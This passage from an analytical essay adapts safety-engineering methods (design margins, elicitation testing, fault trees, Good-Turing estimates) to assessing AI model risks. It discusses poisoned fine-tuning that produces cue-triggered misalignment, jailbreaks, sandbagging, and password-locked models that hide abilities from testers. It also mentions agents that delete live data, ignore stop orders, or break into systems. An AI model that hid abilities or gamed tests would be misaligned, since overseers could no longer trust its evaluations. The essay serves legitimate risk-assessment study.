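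There is little evidence on how large these gains are. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 survey for the claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The survey does contain gains above 1,000, but one came from the training on human examples and ratings mentioned earlier, and the other from combining cleaned maths text with a majority vote over many attempts. For the cleaned text alone, the survey gives only a lower bound of 67 for the gain on maths tests. None of this involved secret material, so the figures are at most a hint that the right data can matter a lot.

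Even publicly known equipment can change a model's hazards. When a company puts a model in control of a robot, a false statement that would have been a nuisance in a chat window can cause a physical accident. So can a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A developer learns little about either risk from testing the model in conversation.

### Fine-tuning

By the rough test, any ability that comes from fine-tuning is an added one, and of all the routes this is the closest to replacing a part in a plant. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Only a few companies could have trained the model, but many could afford to alter it if they had access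 to the weights or to a service that fine-tunes on their behalf. Those that do may take on legal duties of their own.

An engineer who replaces a pump can usually say which other parts of the plant the change affects. Nobody can reliably predict what else fine-tuning will change in a model, because a model has no separate part for each of its functions. Training on one narrow subject can shift behaviour on subjects that seem unrelated. In a harmless example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 19th-century American names that have since fallen out of use. The model then answered questions on other subjects in the manner of someone from the 19th century. Training on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

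*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of training data do not simply add up. The researchers fine-tuned small models on examples associated with an unwanted trait ("poisoned" examples), which in several experiments had little or no effect by themselves. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the trait appeared, but mainly when the prompt contained a particular cue. In one experiment, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% with the cue and barely changed without it.

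These were small models in controlled experiments, and 15.7% is a minority of answers. But a company could have checked each batch of data separately, passed them all, then tested the finished model in ordinary conversation and found nothing wrong. Unlike a nuclear operator, a company that fine-tunes a model has no description of the whole system to check the change against, so it can only retest the altered model, and it may not know which cue to try.

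### Learning during use

The weights of most current models stay fixed until the developer replaces them. Anything such a model appears to remember about a user is text that the software stores and adds to a later prompt. Researchers want models to keep learning from experience, but the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

If they succeed, it will be much harder to distinguish discovered abilities from added ones. The weights would change with every conversation, and two copies of the same model could differ after a month with different customers. Goemans and colleagues warn that a safe model could become unsafe because users deliberately fed it bad data, or because it accidentally forgot its safety training. Change control assumes that each change has a date and a person responsible for it, but these many small changes would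 happen without anyone deciding to make them.

### The base model as a limit

Goemans and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, that the base model still limits what anyone can achieve with scaffolds or extra computing. Big Sleep and the other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so the base model remains the best place to intervene. If this is right, it would help anyone who wants a design basis, because the base model's abilities under the best arrangement available would bound what people could do with it, much as the largest pipe in a reactor bounds the size of a break.

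Quite a lot of evidence supports the objection. Davidson and colleagues noted that many techniques work only once a model is large enough. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also support it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise its history. About a month later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the same two kinds of help. The two scores come from different sets of games, but the gap is far too big for that to explain all of it, and most of it must come from the model. Goemans and colleagues themselves expect complex scaffolds to help more as base models improve.

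They reply that the abilities within easy reach keep rising, so more people can do dangerous things even if the most advanced abilities remain at the frontier. They want rules for companies, agents and cloud providers to complement model testing, not replace it. This is a reasonable answer about policy, and the small Qwen model that matched o3-mini supports it. But they accept the objection that there is a limit to how far anyone can get with a given model, because their reply is only about how many people can reach a given ability.

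Setting a design basis for a model is difficult because nobody knows how to measure the limit of its abilities. A reactor's designers can look up the diameter of its largest pipe, but the best result anyone has got from a model shows only that its limit is at least that high. In July 2026, a competent assessor using a respected benchmark would have put GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games at 13.3%. Two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products nearly tripled that score, and a different setup might raise it again. Davidson and colleagues suggested leaving a safety margin for this reason.

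## Testing for a model's ceiling before release

Aircraft designers also leave a safety margin that they can demonstrate. They work out the heaviest load the wing of a large airliner should meet in service, and must show that the structure can hold 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds. Test engineers often do this by bending a real wing upwards in a rig. The closest equivalent for an AI model is elicitation, which means finding out the most a model can do. Testers push the model harder than they expect users to, record its best performance, and leave a margin between that and the level they judge dangerous.

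Engineers testing a wing have gauges to measure how hard they are pulling on it, but people testing a model have nothing similar. If testers write poor prompts or give the model too little memory, it will fail at tasks it could have done, and the results will look just like those of a model that can't do them. A developer therefore needs an argument that its testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

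### Steps in an elicitation test

Redwood Research's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability test into four steps. The developer picks a measure of harm, builds a safe task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the real harm. For the invented coding agent, the measure might be the number of servers it could break into in a month. Testers cannot let it attack real servers, so they would set up practice ones with known flaws.

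Before testers try to elicit a model's capabilities, they must decide what kind of user to imitate, because a customer with a free weekend, a criminal gang and an intelligence service would get different things out of the same model. A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, then acts as that user.

The testing team usually starts with a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. Otherwise testers could mistake a refusal for an inability, and a customer might later get past the refusal with a jailbreak. The team then tries different prompts, tools and scaffolds, with plenty of computing power for repeated attempts. It can also fine-tune the model on examples of the task, as long as it keeps some tasks aside for the final test. The developer compares the best score with a threshold it set in advance, and leaves a margin because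 people will find better methods after the test.

Testers may want to establish the most a person could achieve with the model. Redwood Research thinks it is fairly simple to assess whether they have done so, because it comes down to comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people, and more skilled people, than all the lone terrorists likely to attempt an attack with the model.

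Testers may also want to estimate the most a model could do of its own accord if it behaved differently in real use. This is harder because the model may sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test, for example to appear safe.

### Redwood Research's two arguments

Redwood Research sets out two arguments that a developer could make to show that a model is not holding back.

To justify testing a helpful-only model with good prompts, a developer can first list the ways a model might underperform. It might be sandbagging, it might have kept some aversion to harmful tasks, or it might imitate how a human would do the task when it has a better method of its own. Helpful-only training should remove any of these habits that also appear during that training. For example, it should remove a general aversion to harm if the developer includes some dangerous tasks. A narrow habit of failing only at the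 few tasks that matter most could survive, so the developer has to argue separately that this is unlikely.

Redwood Research suggests several ways to check whether a model is sandbagging. Testers can look at whether the model can come up with sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it does worse on hard questions than on easy ones, as models normally do. The essay's view was that the models of the time could not sandbag in such a targeted way. That judgement is now old, and developers can't simply reuse it for much stronger models.

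Testers have since used other evidence, including models' written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating. This method depends on people or other models being able to follow the reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became somewhat less readable, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心.

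The other argument supports fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself. Its premises are that a model that sandbags on the test tasks will also sandbag on the training tasks, and that training will remove the sandbagging there. Removing it may not take many examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn.

Training a model to do its best on dangerous tasks may not reveal its full ability. Suppose a developer has ten such tasks, trains the model on five, and tests it on the other five. If the model deliberately underperforms only at secretly cooperating with other copies of itself, and that task is in the test set, training won't correct this. Training on human examples also works badly when the model is better than the people who wrote them, since it may learn to do the task their way. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but a model could avoid trying its best strategies,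 so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research thinks testers could often fix this by telling the model which strategy to try.

Both arguments depend on the model and its surroundings staying fixed. A red team can only stand in for attackers who have today's methods, and practice tasks resemble real use only until real use changes. When the second company turned the chat assistant into a coding agent, the developer's conversational tests no longer resembled what customers did with the model. Redwood Research proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond to bad results. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, the red team would have to stand in for every machine learning researcher in the world.

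### Models trained to hide an ability

Researchers can test an elicitation method by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore full performance without the password.

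Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring back a hidden skill. It could also bring back other hidden skills, even ones locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. They warned that fine-tuning might be unreliable where nobody can supply good demonstrations, as when the model is better at the task than its teachers.

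Later experiments made hidden abilities harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Better prompts still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it for writing code. Late in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute staged a contest in which a red team trained some of five models to underperform, and a team of auditors could not reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well. This makes sandbaggers harder to identify, but it matters less when the goal is to find out how high a model can score.

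These results are fairly good evidence that fine-tuning can find hidden abilities, but Redwood Research points out some limits. The models underperformed because people had trained them to, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might do it differently. Researchers could also tell when they had recovered a model's full performance because they already knew how well it could perform, which testers of a new model don't know.

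### How much further elicitation adds

A margin should be at least as large as the gains people are likely to find after the test. In 2024 METR tried to estimate those gains with GPT-4 by giving a series of agents 195 fairly easy tasks, including repairing faulty servers, writing small programs and answering research questions.

With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, solved 30%. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step, which raised the score to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Two public agent programs did worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so it is also easy to lose performance by accident.

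A developer that tested only the raw model would have missed most of what it could do. The result also suggests that a small margin might be enough once a developer has trained a model well. METR was cautious about this because none of the tasks was designed to measure a dangerous ability, it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. In 2026, two settings nearly tripled a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that the gap can still be large when the test setup lacks something the model needs.

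### Margins and retests in company policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies that twelve companies had published for their most advanced models by December 2025. Seven policies covered eliciting a model's full abilities, and nine covered when or how often the company would test. The policies of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI covered neither.

Some policies specified which version of a model to test. OpenAI's April 2025 policy called for testing a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best scaffolds available. Anthropic's policy called for testing models without the safety training that could hide an ability, on the assumption that outsiders might jailbreak the model or steal its weights.

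OpenAI went further in August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, which anyone would then be able to fine-tune. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its danger threshold. This is probably the closest any developer has come to a proper load test, though the researchers could try only the methods available that summer.

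Companies are vaguer about margins. Those that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to leave a margin for weak elicitation and for gains after the assessment, but the code sets no number.

Under Anthropic's policy in 2024, a model needed a full new assessment if its "effective compute" was at least four times that of the last model to have one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing. That year, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached this threshold, although it was more capable than the company's previous best model.

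Suppose a developer relies on this trigger alone. It tests a model with effective compute *E*, finds it safe, and plans to test again at 4*E*. Suppose also that the model would become dangerous at 4.5*E*, just above the retest point. Then someone builds a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, and on the tasks the scaffold helps with, the old model now performs like one with 5*E*. It has passed both the retest point and the danger level, but nobody has retrained it, so nothing prompts the developer to test again. Gains that large were common in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. Smaller gains can have the same effect, since two independent gains of 2.5 multiply to 6.25.

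The example is simplified, because real gains are usually narrow, and a better scaffold for maths may not help with hacking at all. Anthropic's policy also had a second trigger, which required a new assessment once six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. That assessment would eventually catch the scaffold, but a scaffold can spread online within days, so the developer needs some way of noticing it sooner.

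### What could this actor get out of the model?

Goemans and colleagues think developers should stop trying to find a model's absolute ceiling, because this gets harder as scaffolds and large computing budgets add more to what the model can do. They report that developers increasingly ask a narrower question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?"

For the coding agent, the actor might be a small criminal group with three months, $50,000 for computing, every public scaffold and no access to the weights. A red team can copy those conditions. A developer could also hire a second team with the same budget and compare the results. If the second team did much better, the original estimate was too low.

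This standard depends on choosing the right actors. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer may not anticipate everything its customers could elicit, and a red team can't imitate a government that holds secret data. The time period is also a problem, because an attacker's three months may begin a year after release, when public scaffolds are better. Goemans and colleagues suggest forecasting such improvements. They think this is most promising for gains from extra computing, where researchers are starting to find regular patterns, and harder for scaffolds and restricted data.

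Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control, object to the confidence companies place in such tests. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), they argue that tests can show a model has at least a certain ability but cannot put an upper limit on its abilities. They also think tests cannot reliably forecast future abilities or the risks from a model acting on its own.

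Their argument is strong against any claim to have found a ceiling but weaker against the narrower standard, because they accept that tests can assess some misuse risks if testers make enough effort. A well-funded red team can say something useful about the small criminal group, but much less about a state or a model that can detect testing.

### Abilities that are getting harder to measure

A safety margin only helps if testers can tell how far a model is from the threshold. METR's time horizon is one of the most widely used measures of capability, and it has become less precise as models improve. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, so the range is much wider than a fourfold margin.

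Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this partly to the suite's shortage of long tasks. METR had also estimated, rather than measured, how long humans take to complete many of the long tasks. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical modelling had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found similar problems. When it allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons of individual models changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend is therefore more reliable than the figure for a model that a developer is about to release.

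*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety margin defined as a multiple of the time horizon would be large at one point on the scale and small at another.

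METR has since added longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had nevertheless reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

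When testing a model's hacking ability, testers can more easily collect enough attempts to see a trend, because software can score a break-in automatically. For abilities such as planning a long research project or manipulating people, experts have to judge each attempt, so testers may collect too few.

### Training compute as a guide to ability

Regulators have often used the amount of computing that went into training as a rough substitute for testing. A developer knows the figure before release, and no scaffold can change it. This was reasonable when lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act. Pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text, then took up 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to the research institute Epoch AI. More compute generally meant a larger model trained on more data, with stronger abilities. Developers now rely much more on later training and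 on data generated by other models.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is the threshold in two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A forum user pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the later training stages. Another commenter noted that the largest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

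IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left that year's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform, outside the rules. It also reports Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25. A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would not sort them by ability any better.

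In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text. He suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss summarises broad ability in one number, it can still show improvement when benchmarks have become too easy, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training.

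Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. The essay's figures for four OpenAI models, reproduced by 机器之心, show this problem. The ability index in these figures is Anthropic's version of a scale that combines many benchmarks.

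| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also argues that a developer under such a limit could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how the last part of pretraining runs, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a finished model look weaker on an index of abilities, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

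Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of staff. These evaluators could test models that the companies use internally but have not released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested waiting a few days before using a new internal model for AI research, so that people have time to assess it. That would be long enough to run automated benchmarks, but not to find out what an attacker could do in three months.

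## Listing hazards when the list cannot be closed

A red team can measure how well a model breaks into servers only after somebody has decided that break-ins are worth testing. Engineers call the list of ways a system can cause harm a hazard inventory, and the rest of a safety analysis depends on it. The standard methods for drawing it up date from the 1940s to the 1960s, and all rely on knowing what each piece of the system is for, which nobody knows for most of a trained model.

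### Lists built from parts

Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the parts list. For each component, an engineer lists the ways it can fail and traces how each failure affects the rest of the system. In the table for a reactor's auxiliary feedwater system, one row might be a valve that sticks shut. No water flows through that line, a flow meter shows the loss, and another line makes up for it. The next row might be the same valve sticking open.

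A fault tree runs in the other direction. The analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, such as "no feedwater reaches the steam generators", and works back to its possible causes. Suppose two pumps draw from one tank through a shared valve. The outcome happens if both pumps fail or if the valve is shut. The analyst then splits "pump fails" into a dead motor, a broken shaft and so on, until every branch ends in a simple fault that maintenance records cover. The finished tree shows the smallest sets of faults that produce the outcome, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Here one set is the failure of both pumps, and another is the shut valve alone. Closed valves on the backup feedwater supply were among the faults at Three Mile Island.

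Chemical engineers developed a third method, the hazard and operability study. A team goes through the plant drawings section by section and combines each important quantity, such as flow or temperature, with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". "No flow" leads the team to consider empty tanks. "Reverse flow" leads to less obvious hazards. For example, hot water that leaks backwards into a feedwater pump can turn to steam and stop it from pumping, as happened at several US plants in the 1980s.

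Each method comes to an end. The engineer reaches the last row of the parts list, and the branches of a fault tree stop at component failures and operator errors. A team with 40 sections of pipe, five quantities and seven guide words has 1,400 questions to answer, which is tedious but possible.

A completed hazard analysis can still miss hazards. Failure modes and effects analysis usually takes one fault at a time, so it tends to miss combinations such as a station blackout. A fault tree covers only the outcome the analyst put at the top. An analyst could have listed every rivet and tear strap on the Aloha aircraft and still expected the straps to hold. But when engineers find a gap in such a list, they know where to add the new entry.

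### Applying the methods to the coding agent

The company that built the coding agent can use these methods on the scaffold, because its engineers wrote it and know what each piece does. They could fill several useful pages with possible failures. For example, the permission check might let a forbidden command through, or the program that summarises old messages might drop the customer's instruction to leave the billing system alone.

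Failure modes and effects analysis examines how each part of a system might fail to do its job. An engineer could list an AI model's billions of weights as parts, but nobody gave them jobs. A valve that won't open has failed, but there is no such test for a weight of 0.31. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's internal pieces compute. Despite their best efforts, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) judge in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that modern networks still don't suit part-by-part analysis.

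The engineer could instead treat the whole model as a single part that writes the next command. Its one main failure mode would then be writing the wrong command. That row of the table would cover a deleted database, a leaked password and a misspelled comment, so it would be too broad for the company to act on.

Guide words lead to the same problem. "No command" and "more commands than needed" are sensible prompts for the team, but "other than the intended command" covers everything else that anyone could type into a computer. For a water pipe, by contrast, "other than" means another fluid, and the team can look up which fluids are on the site.

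A fault tree is more useful. For the customer to lose its live database, the agent must have permission to delete it, the agent must issue the command, and the customer must have no recent backup. The company can address the permission and the backup without understanding the model. But the agent might issue the command because it mistakes the live database for a test copy, obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in a file, or decides to rebuild everything from scratch. An analyst can keep adding causes to this branch of the tree but has no parts list to show when it is complete.

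An agent can also do harm when nothing in it has failed, for example by finding a security flaw in a neighbouring server and using it to finish its task. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that AI systems can discover and exploit routes to harm that no analyst has identified. They compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself as it runs. The comparison overstates how much the coding agent changes, because its weights stay fixed until the developer replaces them, though its prompts and scaffold can change from week to week.

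### Working down from harms

Things that can be harmed are easier to list than things a model might do. The coding agent's customers can lose data, money, secrets or working time, whatever the model is capable of. Wisakanto and colleagues rely partly on this idea when they adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. The method estimates how likely and how severe different accidents are, and nuclear analysts use it to study sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core.

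The researchers accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they try to sample the possibilities well. Their taxonomy has four broad categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | what the system can do | planning a long series of steps |
| Domain knowledge | what it knows about a field | common flaws in server software |
| Affordances | what its tools and surroundings let it do | a password for the customer's servers |
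| Impact domains | who or what could suffer | the customer's users, whose records it can read |

These categories come from asking what any agent needs to perceive its surroundings, process information, act and have effects. Below them are four finer levels, the finest of which consists of individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to cover everything, while the lowest two hold examples that assessors must add to for the system they are assessing. Assessors can borrow from existing catalogues. For instance, the "Phishing" entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of hacking techniques, suggests a hazard in which a model writes convincing emails tailored to each victim.

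For each item on the list, assessors trace a chain of events from the system to a harm. They can work forwards from an ability or backwards from a harm, as in a fault tree.

Bottleneck analysis helps assessors decide which chains to look for. They pick one aspect of the system, imagine it at the highest plausible level, and hold everything else constant. If the developer of the chat assistant had done this with affordances, it would have imagined the model with full control of a computer but the same planning and knowledge. That would have put something like the coding agent on the hazard list before anybody built it.

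The phrase "highest plausible level" is the weak point because it has to cover every way people might reconfigure the system. Assessors can identify the highest level of access, since nobody can give an agent more than full control of a machine. But to identify the highest level of hacking ability, they need to know the most the model can do, which elicitation tests cannot establish.

Competence-incompetence analysis divides hazards according to whether the system succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want. An agent that breaks into a neighbouring server shows harmful competence, while one that deletes the wrong folder shows incompetence. The classical methods mostly look for failures, so they are much better at finding hazards of incompetence. Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards of competence to cause larger harms and to be harder to predict.

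They pay particular attention to hazards that combine errors with dangerous skills. Suppose a customer tells the agent to make a failing test pass. The agent works out that old database records are causing the failure, finds an administrator's password in a settings file, and wipes the records. It reasons well at every step but never realises that the database is live. An assessor who looked only for errors or only for dangerous skills could easily miss this hazard.

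Assessors also look for combinations of aspects that are more dangerous together than separately. A taxonomy with 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs, which a team could review, but 19,600 groups of three. The method therefore works through pairs systematically and relies on known or imagined threats to identify larger combinations. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access, which together would allow sophisticated attacks that no two of them would. By that description, a review of pairs would miss this hazard, and assessors would have to think of the three-way combination.

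Assessors then place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, which run from at least 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified.

All this should produce a longer and better-argued list than brainstorming would, but it doesn't show how much is missing. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't fully deal with unknown unknowns and that ready-made categories may narrow assessors' thinking. The spreadsheet that implements the method was an alpha version in early user testing, and the researchers left it to later studies to check how well it covers hazards and whether different teams reach consistent results.

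### Treating discovery as part of the safety case

Lee and colleagues go further and do not require a full list of hazards before release, which they consider infeasible for AI. They propose a reusable outline for a safety case, called "discovery-driven evaluation". It begins with a narrow claim that a system is safe for certain tasks, in a certain context, under certain controls. For the coding agent, the claim might cover editing a copy of the customer's code, with no connection to live servers and a cap on commands per hour.

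The developer must show that these controls are in force. For each hazard that testing finds, it must also explain the cause, fix it, and measure whether the remaining rate is below a set threshold. Testing continues after release, and the results go into the safety case.

The controls matter most here because they are the only part of the argument that covers hazards nobody has found. An agent with no connection to the live database can't delete it, whatever goes wrong in its reasoning. But controls stop only the harms that have to pass through them. An agent that works on a copy of the code can still write a security flaw into it, and the customer will then install the flaw on the live servers.

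The rest of the argument concerns hazards already on the list. A developer that has found and fixed 40 hazards can show that those 40 are now rare, but that doesn't show that the hazards it has yet to find are rare. Lee and colleagues ask for evidence that testing coverage is complete, though their outline includes no way to measure completeness. They also warn that explaining a failure afterwards depends on expert judgement and is prone to confirmation bias, so a developer might fix the wrong cause.

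The case study applies a different outline, based on comparison, so it doesn't test this one. It examines a pilot system in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. The reviews were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the AI and 3.0% with two humans. One could compare the coding agent with human programmers in the same way, but only for mistakes that somebody has thought to count.

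Safety engineers have objected to the way AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, not merely because test flights didn't crash. They say the argument in safety cases for advanced AI is mostly that a finished model is safe to release because testers have found nothing wrong with it.

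Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers are inconsistent about what counts as a hazard. One influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, take a broader view that includes help with making weapons. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes hazardous only once the damage could reach billions, and who would decide. In safety engineering, a hazard is any potential source of harm, and analysts rate its severity separately. If the definition includes a minimum severity, a coding agent that sometimes ignores orders to stop won't appear on the list until ignoring one could cause a disaster.

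Feakins and colleagues recommend practices such as keeping a hazard log, a running record of the hazards an organisation must deal with. The organisation can link this record to the actions it has assigned. The researchers think AI developers already have much of the material for this in their test results and system cards, the reports companies publish about a model's abilities and risks.

But their own sample argument also has a gap. They argue that an AI system won't lead to a catastrophe by showing that developers have controlled two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Such a short list isn't a serious fault in an illustration, but a full version would have to argue that no other event could cause a catastrophe. A hazard log can't support that claim, because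 it records only what people have already identified.

The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues has the same difficulty. They argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe because it stays below a set of limits on dangerous abilities. The argument allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompts and a set amount of further training, and the developer must write a new safety case once people exceed either. This is a sensible precaution against growth in the listed abilities, but it doesn't help with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to list.

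### Estimating the unseen part

Statisticians can estimate how much is missing from a list without knowing how long the full list is. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the Enigma codes during the Second World War. Ecologists later used it to estimate how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't yet recorded.

Suppose that the company behind the coding agent records every failure and sorts the failures by type. The Good-Turing estimate is

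chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

where *f₁* is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the total number of failures. If the log contains 400 failures and 25 types have appeared only once, the estimate is 25/400, or about 6%. Roughly one in every 16 further failures should be of a kind that isn't in the log.

To see why this works, we can imagine removing one of the 400 failures at random. There is a 6.25% chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 399, because 25 of the 400 are the only failures of their type. The next failure should be about as likely to be of a new type, provided that it comes from the same source.

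The algebra is similar. If type *i* makes up a share p(i) of all failures, the expected number of types seen exactly once is

E[f₁] = Σ n · p(i) · (1 − p(i))^(n−1)

Dividing by *n* leaves Σ p(i) · (1 − p(i))^(n−1), which is the chance that the last failure is of a type not seen in the earlier ones. The company doesn't need to know any of the shares or how many types exist.

Marcel Böhme, a software researcher, applied this idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018). Testers often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to see what breaks. Böhme treated each input as a caught animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The Good-Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of behaviour, which helps testers judge the remaining risk.

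*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends this to testing that has found no errors. An error would be a new species, so the chance of an error on the next input can't exceed the chance of a new species. The company could use this for severe harms by sorting all of the agent's runs, not only the failures, by type of behaviour. If 10,000 runs included no disaster and 30 types of behaviour appeared exactly once, the estimated chance of a disaster on the next run is at most 30/10,000, or 0.3%. That is too high to be reassuring, but further testing can lower it.

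The estimate is also fairly accurate when there is a lot of data. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/n, so with 400 failures the typical error is less than 5 percentage points. This bound is loose for an estimate of 6%, but it covers the worst case, and the real error is usually smaller.

The 6% is the share of future failures, not of tasks, that will be of types missing from the log. These failures could come from one fairly common type that the company happened to miss or from hundreds of very rare ones, and the 6% doesn't measure how severe they will be. If the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and fails at 2% of them, that makes 200 failures a day, of which about 12 would be of new types.

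The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the failures. A reviewer might count deleting a file in the wrong folder and deleting a file with a similar name as one type or two. If finer sorting turned the 25 one-off types into 60, the estimate would rise to 15%. If every failure counted as its own type, it would be 100%. Fuzzers can often avoid this problem because software can sort inputs automatically, for example by which lines of the program they trigger. The company would have to set its sorting rules in advance and keep to them.

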